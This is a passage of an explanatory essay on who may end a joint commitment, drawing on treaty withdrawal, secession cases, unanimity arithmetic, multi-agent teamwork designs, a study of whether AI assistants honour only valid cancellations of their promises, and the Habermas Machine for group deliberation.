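North Korea's ambassador confirmed this in October, writing that his country had no difficulties with the Covenant itself and that the resolution's supporters should declare the resolution void. On 12 November Annan told the parties that withdrawal seemed impossible unless all of them consented. North Korea did not formally back down, but in 2000 it submitted another report on its compliance, as parties to the Covenant must.

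### Whose agreement matters?

The Human Rights Committee, a group of experts who monitor the Covenant, also responded to the episode. Its *General Comment 26 (61)* cites much of the same evidence about the drafters' intentions and concludes that no party may withdraw. Another reason it gives is that the Covenant's rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them even if its government changes or the country breaks up.

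This reason is hard to reconcile with a rule based on the parties' consent. If the rights belong to North Koreans, it is hard to see how 139 foreign governments could release their government from respecting them. Annan allowed for such a release if every party agreed, but the Committee mentioned no such exception in its conclusion. Gilbert gives the power of release to the people who made a commitment together, whereas the Committee was protecting people who had not made the commitment themselves and whose government wanted to withdraw from it.

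The second exception in Article 56 also makes it harder to cite treaty law in support of Gilbert. In an early draft of the rule, the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock listed kinds of treaty that a party should be able to leave, including trade agreements, alliances and treaties for technical cooperation. These are the treaties under which governments most obviously do things together, and an ally who leaves may expose the others to attack. North Korea's departure from the Covenant would have harmed the other governments much less. If the law were protecting partners in a joint enterprise, one would expect it to be stricter about alliances than about human rights treaties.

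Gilbert can reply that governments usually understand their alliances to be temporary. Francis Vallat, who introduced the British amendment that became the second exception, said it would apply to treaties "intrinsically temporary in character". But on this reply, the exception covers a large share of cooperation between states. The default then applies mainly to treaties that lay down general law or protect outsiders, and there are other reasons to hold governments to those treaties.

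### A treaty with a way out

The European Union's founding treaties once had no exit clause either, so a member that wanted to leave would have had to argue that the members' intentions or the nature of the union gave it a right to, or get all the others to consent. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since December 2009, added an exit clause. A member that decides to withdraw must notify the European Council, where the heads of the member governments meet. The Union must then negotiate an agreement with it on the terms. If they have not concluded one within two years, the member leaves anyway, unless it and all the other members agree to extend the period.

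Article 50 requires unanimity to delay a departure but not to leave. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017, needed the agreement of all 27 other governments each time it wanted more time, and left in January 2020. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a member may cancel its notice without the others' permission at any time before it has left.

This is consistent with Gilbert, because every member government had ratified the treaty that introduced Article 50 and so agreed in advance that any of them could leave. A member's ability to leave depends heavily on what the parties write down while they are still on good terms. Of two groups of governments with equally close ties, one may let a member leave with two years' notice while the other requires every member's consent. Adding an exit clause to the second group's treaty would also require every member's consent, so a government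 that expects to benefit from its veto can block the change.

### Texas and its bonds

The American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. White* (1869), began as a dispute over bonds. The United States gave Texas $5 million in bonds in 1851 to settle a boundary claim, and some were still in the state's treasury when the Civil War began ten years later. In January 1865 the Confederate government of Texas agreed to sell 135 of the bonds, and 76 more that it held in England, to George White and John Chiles in return for medicines and tools for combing cotton. After the war a new state government sued to recover them. It could bring the suit directly in the Supreme Court only if Texas was one of the United States, and Chiles argued that Texas had left in 1861.

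A Texas convention adopted an ordinance of secession, and voters approved it by 34,794 to 11,235. Texas withdrew its members from Congress, joined the Confederacy and went to war. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that the ordinance was "absolutely null". He reasoned that the original states had declared their union perpetual, then adopted the Constitution to make it "more perfect", and that Texas had joined on the same terms in 1845. It could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States".

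Chase thought admission to the Union was more than a compact, because it made Texas part of a single political body. This is close to Gilbert's view that a joint commitment is not a set of separate promises, and that someone who joins an existing one is bound in the same way as its founders. But Chase did not say how many states had to consent. If a constitutional amendment would be enough, three quarters of the states could let Texas leave even if the rest objected, whereas under Gilbert's default a single state could keep it in.

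A state could still leave by Chase's other route, revolution, much as a walker can always turn round and go home. If it won, it would be independent in fact, but under Chase's opinion it would have had no legal right to leave.

Texas remained a member of the Union while it was in revolt, but it did not keep all its privileges. In the Court's view, its obligations continued, but it could not have sued while a government hostile to the United States controlled it. The Court also declined to treat everything that had happened since 1861 as void, holding that an unlawful government's acts should generally stand if they were necessary to peace and good order, such as those that protected marriages and transfers of property.

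About three quarters of voters had favoured secession, but enslaved Texans had no vote. Once they were free, the Court regarded them as part of the people of Texas, to whom the Constitution guaranteed a republican government. So even when a large majority of voters backs a member state's decision to leave, the people with most to lose may not have agreed to it.

### Quebec and the duty to negotiate

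In 1995 voters in Quebec narrowly rejected sovereignty, and the Canadian government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether a yes vote would have allowed the province to leave unilaterally. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court answered that it would not. Secession would require a constitutional amendment, negotiated with the other provinces and the federal government. International law gave Quebec no right to leave unilaterally either, since its people were neither colonised nor oppressed and had full access to government.

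So far this resembles *Texas v. White*. But the judges went on to reject two "absolutist propositions". One was that a yes vote would oblige the rest of Canada to accept secession and discuss only the practical details. The other was that the rest of Canada could ignore the vote. They put a duty to negotiate in place of both, and it works as follows:

1. A clear majority in the province votes for secession in answer to a clear question.
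2. The federal government and the other provinces must then negotiate, and so must the province that wants to leave.
3. The talks cover whether it will leave as well as on what terms. They have to address the interests of all the governments and the rights of minorities, including Indigenous peoples.
4. The province may lawfully leave only once the negotiations have produced an amendment.

The Canadian rule falls between a veto and a free exit. On the walk to the bank, José could not go home just by announcing it, and Marta could not just reply "No" and walk on. She would have to hear why he wanted to stop, take his tiredness seriously and consider what might make his going acceptable, such as his carrying the bags as far as the corner. He would have to consider her reasons in the same way. Gilbert's rule sets no such limits on how Marta may refuse. The Canadian rule is stricter on José than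 Roth's intermediate view, because being heard would not be enough to free him.

The outcome then depends on what happens if the talks fail. Article 50 also requires negotiation, but it sets a deadline after which the member leaves even without an agreement, so the others have a reason to settle. Canada has no such deadline. The judges admitted that even good-faith negotiations might reach an impasse, and declined to speculate about what would follow. Legally, the province would still be in Canada, just as it would after a veto.

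The Supreme Court of Canada called the duty to negotiate binding, but it set no deadline and left politicians to decide whether a majority was clear and whether each side was negotiating properly. One might object that this is hardly a duty, but the Court expected pressure to come from abroad. If Quebec negotiated reasonably, met "unreasonable intransigence" and declared independence anyway, other countries would be more likely to recognise it than if it had refused to talk. Their recognition would not make the secession lawful in retrospect, but it could make it succeed. Each side therefore risks something by obstructing talks, though how much depends on foreign governments with interests of their own.

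The start of the process is also open to abuse. Under the Clarity Act, which the Canadian Parliament passed in 2000, the federal House of Commons decides whether the question and the majority in a secession referendum were clear. The federal side therefore decides whether it has a duty to negotiate with the province that wants to leave.

Still, there are good reasons to insist on clarity. On 19 October 2026 Albertans voted on whether to remain in Canada or to begin a process that could lead to a binding referendum on separation. NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Referendum Results* (2026) gives unofficial totals of about 76 per cent for remaining and 24 per cent for beginning the process. According to KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), some of the 24 per cent did not want to leave but were expressing frustration with the federal government.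 If a majority made up partly of such voters had chosen to begin the process, it would have been wrong to read the result as a decision to secede. Majorities of the ballots counted by then also favoured more provincial control over immigration and the selection of judges, so many Albertans seem to want different terms of membership.

Quebec may test the duty first. The separatist Parti Québécois won the provincial election in October 2026. The Associated Press' *Quebec separatist party that promises another independence referendum projected to win election* (2026) reports that the party's leader has promised a referendum after Donald Trump leaves office, and that support for sovereignty is about 30 per cent. ABC Color's *Quebec devuelve el soberanismo al centro de la política canadiense, pero debilitado* (2026) reports that the amendments needed after a yes vote might require the agreement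 of the federal government and seven provinces with half the population, or of every province for some changes.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

The chance of agreement can differ greatly between those two requirements. Suppose that Quebec has voted to leave, the negotiators have drafted terms, and the federal government and the nine other provinces each independently favour them with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all ten agree is about 35 per cent, as in the earlier example of ten people. If seven provinces are enough and Quebec is one of them, the terms need the support of the federal government and at least six of the other nine provinces. The chance of that is about 89 per cent, leaving aside the condition about population.

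If each of *n* members favours ending a commitment with probability *p*, the chance that they all do is *p* to the power *n*. The last column of the table uses 139, the number of other parties North Korea would have had to persuade.

| Chance that each member agrees | All of 10 agree | All of 20 agree | All of 139 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | less than 1 in 2 million |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | less than 0.1% |
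| 99% | 90% | 82% | 25% |

If each member of a group of twenty has a 0.9 probability of favouring an end to their commitment, on average eighteen want to end it and two do not. The commitment still survives 88 per cent of the time, because ending it requires everyone's consent. This is good for the two if they stand to lose a great deal. The Supreme Court of Canada defended supermajority requirements, arguing that they force the majority to address minority interests before making changes. But a member who dislikes change or bears a grudge can use a veto as easily as one who would lose her livelihood. In either case the eighteen remain bound, including any whom the commitment is harming.

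A veto also protects only those who hold one, and in treaties and federations the holders are governments. Indigenous peoples in Quebec could rely on the duty to consider their rights, but they would have no veto under the amending rules that ABC Color describes, because those rules count the consent of governments and an Indigenous nation is not a province.

The calculation assumes that members decide independently, which they seldom do. They may all respond to the same event, such as the end of the war for which they formed an alliance. If the war has a 90 per cent chance of ending, and all ten governments want to dissolve the alliance if, and only if, it ends, then the probability that each favours dissolution is 0.9, and so is the probability that all ten do. Members' interests can also be opposed. If ten members share a fund that always benefits exactly one of them at the expense of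 the other nine, and each is equally likely to be the one who benefits, then each again favours ending the arrangement with a probability of 0.9, but the ten never agree, because whoever benefits objects. The probability of unanimity can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.9, even though each member's own probability is 0.9 in every case.

Members can also bargain. Suppose that ending a commitment would gain eighteen members $1,000 each and cost the other two $4,000 each. The eighteen could contribute $500 each and pay the two $4,500 each, and all twenty would be better off. Unanimity would then be easier to reach than the table suggests. But once the eighteen start paying for consent, any of them can claim to oppose ending the commitment and ask for $4,500 too. If several do, the payments come to more than the rest would gain, and the commitment continues although nearly everyone would rather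 end it.

A duty to negotiate in good faith forbids this kind of bluff, but it is hard to enforce because someone has to distinguish a member defending a real interest from one holding out for money. The Canadian judges thought a court could not do this reliably because it would not have the negotiators' information, so they left the matter to elected politicians and their voters.

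## Software agents: who may drop a shared goal or cancel a promise

Software agents are programs that pursue goals with some independence. When several agents share a task, their designers must specify in the code what each agent does if it has a reason to stop. They can't put off the question, as governments can when they sign a treaty that doesn't say how a party may leave. Designers have made an agent's exit depend on telling the others, paying them, or getting a release from whoever it made a promise to.

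### A goal that nobody may drop in silence

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate using road signs, but they are not a team. Drivers who decide to travel in convoy seem to act more like a single agent with its own goals. This resembles Gilbert's idea of doing something "as a body", but Cohen and Levesque define the convoy's goal in terms of what the individual drivers believe and want.

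The theory starts with a single agent. In lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone, an agent with a persistent goal *p* keeps wanting *p* unless *p* comes true, *p* is impossible, or some background condition *q* fails. Suppose Ines is driving to a campsite. Her goal *p* is to get there, and *q* is that the campsite is open. She keeps her goal until she arrives, finds that she can't get there, or learns that the campsite has closed.

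Now suppose that Ines, Tom and Priya drive there in convoy. If sharing the goal meant only that each intends to do his or her part and they all know this, Ines could hear on the radio that the campsite had closed, drop her intention and take the next exit while the others drove on. To prevent this, one could require the drivers to keep these intentions, and know that they have them, until they all know that the trip is over. This is too strict, because Ines cannot go on intending to reach a campsite that she believes is closed. The requirement would fail as soon as one driver learned such news before the others.

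Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, proposed a formal definition of joint commitment to a goal. It became known as a joint persistent goal, and Milind Tambe sets out its conditions in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve *p*, relative to *q*, if and only if:

1. All the members mutually believe that *p* is currently false.
2. They mutually know that they all want *p* to become true.
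3. They mutually believe that each of them will hold *p* as a weak goal until they mutually know that *p* is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant (because *q* is false).

Mutual belief is like common knowledge, but with belief in place of knowledge. A member holds *p* as a weak goal if she either believes that *p* is false and wants it to become true, or has privately concluded that *p* is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant and has committed herself to making that conclusion mutually believed.

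So when Ines hears the news, she may stop trying to reach the campsite, but she must let Tom and Priya know. If Tom's phone is off, she has to try again. Levesque and his colleagues consider it important that the theory predicts what team members will often need to tell one another.

Ines does not need the others' agreement to leave, as she would under Gilbert's default rule, but she does need the right kind of reason. If she is merely bored with driving, the definition does not allow her to drop the goal, even if she announces that she is leaving, because the campsite is still open and reachable. Under Gilbert's rule, she could at least ask the others to release her.

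The condition *q* can change this. If the drivers make their goal relative to "all three of us still want to go", Ines can make the goal irrelevant by losing interest, and then she only has to tell the others. Patty and Fred had this understanding on Fifth Avenue. If *q* is "we have not all agreed to call it off", a change of plan needs everyone's consent, as Gilbert holds. The theory therefore allows very different rules of exit, depending on what a team puts into *q*.

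The case is less clear if Tom thinks the radio report is wrong. Ines no longer has to want to reach the campsite, but she is still committed to making it mutually believed that the campsite is closed, so she has to keep trying to convince Tom.

### The commander that flew home alone

Tambe used joint persistent goals to fix coordination failures among simulated helicopter pilots, which he and others had built for military training. Each pilot was a separate program with hand-written plans for coordinating with the rest. These plans kept failing in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one run, a company commander broke off an engagement and returned to base alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the other pilots waited indefinitely for its report.

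Tambe's system, STEAM, gave each pilot about 300 general rules of teamwork. Before a team starts an activity, its leader broadcasts a request and every other member has to confirm. In the underlying theory, one refusal prevents the joint goal from forming, just as one unwilling person can prevent a joint commitment in Gilbert's theory. Once the activity has begun, a pilot can end it only by updating the team's shared beliefs, so the commander has to tell its company that the engagement is over.

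In STEAM, any member can end a joint commitment for the whole team, provided its reason is on a list the programmers wrote. If one pilot sees enemy tanks on the route, it broadcasts that the flight plan is over and gives the tanks' position, and the whole company takes evasive action. Gilbert, by contrast, gives each member a veto over ending the commitment. STEAM's rule works well for pilots with the same mission and similar information, but it would be dangerous in a team whose members could gain by raising a false alarm.

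STEAM's designers did not work out how pilots should negotiate when they disagree. A subordinate that would have chosen another activity follows the leader's choice. In Gilbert's terms this is a non-basic case, like Rex's, except that the programmers chose the procedure and the pilots never accepted it.

Messages have a cost, since they use radio time and can reveal the company's position. STEAM's pilots report the end of an activity only if

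*τ* × *C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub>

where *τ* is the probability that the others don't already know, *C*<sub>mt</sub> is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and *C*<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the message. Tambe used only rough values such as "low" and "high", but invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the others have missed something, and a message costs 2. If the pilots have just passed a landmark and confusion would cost 10, the expected loss from silence is 0.5, so nobody reports it. If the news is a tank and confusion would cost 1,000, the expected loss is 50, and a pilot sends the message.

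In Tambe's tests, a team that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as a team that followed this rule, and its attack simulation could not run in real time with more than six pilots. A team that communicated very little got stuck on the way to the battle position.

The only purpose of notice is therefore to keep teammates informed. If they can all see the commander turn for home, the commander need not tell them. People seem to expect more from each other, since participants in the car-pushing experiment thought Alexander should tell Will he was leaving, even though Will would almost certainly have noticed.

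STEAM also has a rule for pilots that leave one role to fill another. If a scout crashes, another pilot may take its place without the others' consent, but only if the team can spare it from its current job. The replacement must announce the change.

### Leaving for a price

Unlike STEAM's pilots, agents that trade on behalf of different owners have interests of their own, so a rule of exit has to allow for the temptation to leave. In the 1990s the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed leveled commitment contracts, which set a penalty for each side in advance. Either side may leave without giving a reason by paying its penalty to the other.

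Suppose a shop's agent hires a courier's agent to deliver a load on Friday for $100. The delivery costs the courier $60 and is worth $150 to the shop, so the courier gains $40 and the shop gains $50. Either may cancel by paying $50. On Thursday someone offers the courier another job for the same van. If the courier takes it, the shop has to pay a replacement $130 and gains only $20 from the delivery.

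| What the courier would earn from the other job | Courier stays | Courier leaves without paying | Courier leaves and pays $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | courier $40, shop $50 | courier $60, shop $20 | courier $10, shop $70 |
| $140 | courier $40, shop $50 | courier $140, shop $20 | courier $90, shop $70 |

The courier would take either job if leaving were free, but with the penalty it takes only the one worth $140, and the shop is better off too. Unlike the Pattern Makers' League's fines, a leveled contract is designed to let an agent leave when it has enough to gain.

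Too large a penalty can prevent an exit that would raise the agents' combined gain. If the other job were worth $80, leaving would raise the two agents' combined gain from $90 to $100, but the courier would stay because it would have only $30 left after paying the penalty. It would leave if the penalty were $30, the amount the shop loses.

Under Gilbert's default rule, the courier would have to ask the shop to release it. The shop could demand anything from $30 to $100 to let it take the job worth $140, and the job might go to someone else while they haggled. A price fixed beforehand avoids this. Gilbert could treat that price as a background understanding because both sides accepted it when they made the contract, so a courier that paid it would not be at fault. The courier would be using an option the shop had given it, unlike a builder who pays a penalty for finishing late.

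A penalty can also discourage an agent from saying that it wants to leave. Suppose the shop's customer has cancelled, so the shop wants to get out too. Whichever side leaves first pays the other $50, so each has a reason to wait. They may carry out a delivery that neither wants, though either could have suggested cancelling it without a penalty. Tossut saw a similar problem with asking for permission, which warns the other player. Sandholm and Lesser analysed this kind of waiting and found that both sides could still expect to do better than under a contract that neither could leave.

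### When one of three stops answering

A contract between two parties ends if one leaves, but in a larger group the others may still be committed to each other. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) represents this with shapes. A point stands for one agent's commitment, a line connects two agents who are committed to each other, and a filled triangle connects three. Three agents who have only made agreements in pairs form an empty triangle. This distinction is consistent with Gilbert's view that a joint commitment is more than a set of agreements between pairs.

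In the running example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party. If Carla replies that she can't come, she is committed to staying away, and she can't expect Alex to have room for her if she turns up. If she doesn't reply, the model has no point for her, and she is not committed either way. A group is jointly committed to something in a given situation if all its members are present in it and the thing holds in every situation where they have the same individual commitments.

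Suppose Alex and Carla have said they will come, and Baldo has said he will let them know. The model has two triangles, one in which he comes and one in which he doesn't, and the line between Alex and Carla belongs to both. Then Baldo stops answering. Removing him removes both triangles but leaves the line. Alex and Carla are therefore still jointly committed to coming, but the three are no longer jointly committed to anything. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana say that Baldo violates his earlier commitment by withdrawing.

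The line remains because every shape in the model includes all its smaller parts, so any three-way commitment contains a commitment between each pair. This is reasonable for a party, but suppose three people agreed to carry a piano that takes three to lift, and one dropped out. The other two would remain committed to doing their shares of a job they could no longer do. To avoid this, someone using the logic would have to add the condition that each lifts only if the others do. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana discuss a similar case, in which Baldo and Carla will each come only if the other does. They model it with one triangle where both come and another where neither does.

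Baldo's exit takes effect without the others' agreement, even though it is a violation. In Gilbert's theory he would still be a party, and Alex and Carla could decide whether to hold him to what he had said. The logic cannot represent a person in this position, because one of its axioms states that whatever a group is jointly committed to is the case. This holds only if agents are faithful to their commitments, and Cignarale and Rincon Galeana leave unfaithful agents for future work. If Baldo stays at home, the model cannot describe him as still committed to coming. Much of what Gilbert says about breach and rebuke concerns people who fail to do what they are still committed to doing.

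### Visitors who wander away from a robot

A person may also leave a task that she shares with a machine. A robot called Rackham guided visitors around the Space City museum between 2002 and 2005. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, use it to illustrate how a robot might manage commitments, though they had not yet built such a system. The robot would tell a visitor to follow it and check that she did. If she wandered off, it would stop, look back and wait, then approach her and ask whether everything was all right. It would also have to apologise and slow down if it went too fast and she called "Wait for me!"

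Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, consider the objection that a robot cannot commit itself because it only does what someone programmed it to do. They set the objection aside and ask how to design robots that people treat as if they were committed. They suggest, for example, that a patient might take her pills more regularly if she had made a commitment to a robot nurse.

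A patient like this may feel bound when she isn't, as Sam did with his dog. If the robot can't be a party to a commitment, she owes it nothing. A sense of obligation might still be good for her health, but it would be hard to justify using that feeling to keep a bored museum visitor on a tour. The patient would also have trouble getting released. She might reasonably ask her doctor to release her, but the robot would need some rule for recognising the doctor's authority to do so.

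### Who may cancel an assistant's promise?

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, proposed such a rule in 1999 for promises between software agents. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws on it. In that paper, a commitment consists of a debtor agent, a creditor, an action the debtor owes the creditor, and a condition that triggers the action. The creditor may release the debtor, and so may the context, which is the organisation whose policies govern the commitment.

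For a promise between two parties, Singh's rule is close to Gilbert's view. She requires both to agree to a release, but a promisor who wants to be free is unlikely to object. The two views differ more over the organisation's power. Singh's rule would allow a company to let its software drop a promise to an employee who wanted it kept, while Gilbert's view would allow this only if the employee had accepted the arrangement.

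Wei and colleagues tested whether current language models follow a rule like Singh's when they work as assistants in a team's chat channel. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and it promises to. After some unrelated chat, someone cancels the request. Later the channel receives an automatic message that the agenda is final, and the assistant either books the room or doesn't.

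They wrote 15 versions of this story. In some, the cancellation comes from Alice or a colleague she has named to decide for her, and the assistant should drop the promise. In others, it comes from another colleague, her manager or a bot. The speaker may cancel outright or only hint that nobody needs the room. In some versions a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled, and the assistant should ask her. A colleague may instead claim that the room is closed, which the assistant should check. In one version, Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead.

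Wei and colleagues combined these versions with eight kinds of task, three wordings, and a short or long wait before the condition was met. They ran each combination with and without a written policy that only the requester or someone she names may cancel, and that a manager may not do so by default. Of the resulting 1,440 episodes, they used 360 to adjust their prompts and the automatic judge, and they report results for the other 1,080.

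An assistant can mistakenly carry out a promise after a valid release, or mistakenly drop one on the word of someone without standing to release it. Wei and colleagues measured both mistakes, because an assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the second but always make the first. The table gives percentages without the policy and then with it.

| Model | Acts after a valid release | Drops the promise, without asking, for someone without standing | Drops the promise when nobody cancelled |
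|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 8 → 6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 8 → 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 64 → 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 31 → 25 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 36 → 28 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 17 → 17 |

The middle column includes managers only when there was a policy, because it is debatable whether a manager may cancel without one. The last column shows that Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so its 61 per cent is mostly forgetting.

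Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acted on a promise after being validly released from it, and the transcripts suggest that they had lost track of the release. In one, the assistant answers "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and books the room a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol seldom made this mistake, but without the policy they dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs when a colleague cancelled it outright, and in 97 and 100 per cent when the manager did.

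The sender's rank mattered more when the message was vague. gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 86 per cent of runs after a hint from the manager, compared with 22 per cent after a hint from a colleague. It usually checked with Alice when a colleague reported that she had cancelled, but never when the report came from the manager.

Nearly every model also let a colleague revive a request that Alice had cancelled. Without the policy, five of the six did so in at least 67 per cent of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8 per cent. The policy reduced this to 11 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, but Gemma still did so in 94 per cent of runs.

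### What a policy and a ledger change

With the written policy, the larger models dropped far fewer promises for people without standing. The policy barely helped models that had lost track of a release, and gpt-6-luna acted after valid releases more often with the policy than without it.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models extra information, without the policy, to find out what they lacked. When reminded whom the promise was owed to, most models wrongly dropped fewer promises. But the reminder also made three of the four models that often acted after a release do so more often, and Gemma's rate rose from 53 to 74 per cent of runs. The reminder still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding a line recording her release cut Gemma's rate to 32 per cent and gpt-6-luna's from 37 to 3 per cent.

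In another test, five of the models kept their own ledger of promises and any changes to them. Without the policy, keeping a ledger almost eliminated cases in which a model acted on a promise after a valid release, except with Llama. But the models also recorded cancellations by people without standing as releases in 42 to 85 per cent of runs, and then acted on those records. The table gives the percentage of episodes that each model handled correctly. If a model dropped the promise because of Alice's delegate or because the task was impossible, it also had to tell Alice for the episode to count as correct.

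| Model | Neither | Ledger only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 33 | 44 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 35 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 39 | 63 | 73 |
| gpt-6-luna | 29 | 43 | 49 | 83 |

All five models did best with both, though only gpt-6-luna's improvement over the policy alone was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Wei and colleagues left out gpt-6.1-sol because it never acted after a valid release. That model handled 81 per cent of episodes correctly with the policy alone.

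The episodes were synthetic and in English, and only Alice answered the assistant's questions. In one kind of task, the request left out the text of an announcement. Some models sensibly asked for the text, never received it and so posted nothing. This accounts for every promise that gpt-6.1-sol dropped when nobody had cancelled. That model also judged whether an assistant's message to Alice had asked her about the promise or told her that it was off, though Wei and colleagues checked a sample of its judgements against a person's.

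They also decided for themselves which answers were right, so the results do not show what office workers expect. If Bob is going to the same meeting as Alice and says nobody needs the room, many people would think it reasonable for the assistant to take his word.

### A promise to the whole team

In every episode, the assistant makes its promise to one requester. Suppose Alice, Bob and Chen all ask for the room and the assistant promises it to all three. Then Alice says "Don't bother". The written policy lets "the requester" cancel, and Alice is a requester, so an assistant could follow the policy and leave Bob and Chen without a room.

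If Alice, Bob and Chen are separate creditors under Singh's rule, Alice can give up only her own claim, and the assistant still owes the room to Bob and Chen. Gilbert's default also keeps the promise in force until Bob and Chen agree to cancel it. If the assistant and the team had a joint persistent goal, Alice's reason for cancelling would matter. If she knew the meeting was off, the booking would be pointless and everyone would need to be told, but if she had just decided not to go, the goal would stand.

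An assistant can ask Bob and Chen with two messages, so requiring everyone's consent is much less of a burden here than among 139 governments. But Chen might never reply. The team could agree beforehand that silence until Thursday evening counts as consent, which would be a background understanding in Gilbert's sense. If the company that runs the assistant only put this rule in the settings, Chen might not know about it, and he could fairly complain on Friday that he had never agreed to give up the room.

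## AI that states a group's position and the people who disagree

Software can make promises to a group's members, and it can also write the group's position for them, even if they never speak to each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this, called the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Unlike Roz, a member who rejects the machine's statement has not said "Yes, indeed" to anyone.

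### From private opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members, and a round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, given what he or she wrote.
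4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects the group's initial statement.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the participants also rank.
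7. They choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If none does, the method compares chains of victories. Suppose three participants rank A above B above C, and the other two rank C above B above A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it becomes the group's statement, even though two of the five participants ranked it last and nobody ranked B last.

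Those two can object in their critiques. To find out how much this helps, Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line between a plain "no" and a plain "yes" to the question, then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group's statement. The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If everyone in the majority stood at 1 and everyone in the minority at 0, the statement would move from 0.71 to 0.64. Dissenters gained something by objecting, but a shift of this size could easily leave them with a statement they still reject.

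### What the experiments found

In total, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to write statements for the rest. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants did not write critiques in this test. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no clear difference between the machine's and the mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view.

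In three other sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured it just because it came later and they had worked on it. In another experiment, some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques, and participants ranked these lower.

People's opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Participants who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge in this way. The cause may be the mediation rather than the AI, since opinions converged similarly when the group had preferred a human mediator's statement.

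The team repeated the procedure in three weekly online sessions with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and found similar levels of endorsement and convergence. Opinions shifted on some questions, such as asylum policy, but not on Brexit.

These results are good evidence that the machine can write statements that many members of a small group like. But after a third of the rounds they took part in, participants said their original opinion expressed their current view better than the group's final statement did.

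### Successors and critics

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers how to use the machine with larger groups. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But an objection recorded in one table's statement might disappear two levels up, and the person who raised it could not rank any further statements unless the procedure let her. The paper also suggests showing participants the machine's predictions about them so that they can correct its mistakes.

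Other researchers have focused on the voting rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes an approach that guarantees minority groups some influence and lets them avoid the statements they disagree with most. In the three-statement example, such a rule could let the two dissenters block A and the other three members block C, leaving B.

Flechtner (2026) points out in *The Deliberative Deficit* that participants may rank a statement highly because they have reasoned their way to common ground, or because the model has found wording that nobody minds much. He calls the Habermas Machine's result underdetermined rather than wrong. His preferred test compares participants in pairs. If two people weigh the relevant considerations similarly, they should also rank the policies similarly, and if they weigh them differently, their rankings should differ to match. A group can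 do well on this test while its members still disagree about what to do.

This objection affects how well a statement shows what people think after deliberating. It has less to do with whether the statement binds them, because on Gilbert's account people can commit themselves to a view without sharing any reasoning, as Roz and Mark did.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that a system which optimises for consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation is supposed to express. In Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think that people should organise deliberation around reaching a consensus. But Tessler and colleagues allow for a group statement that records both what the group agrees on and what it doesn't.

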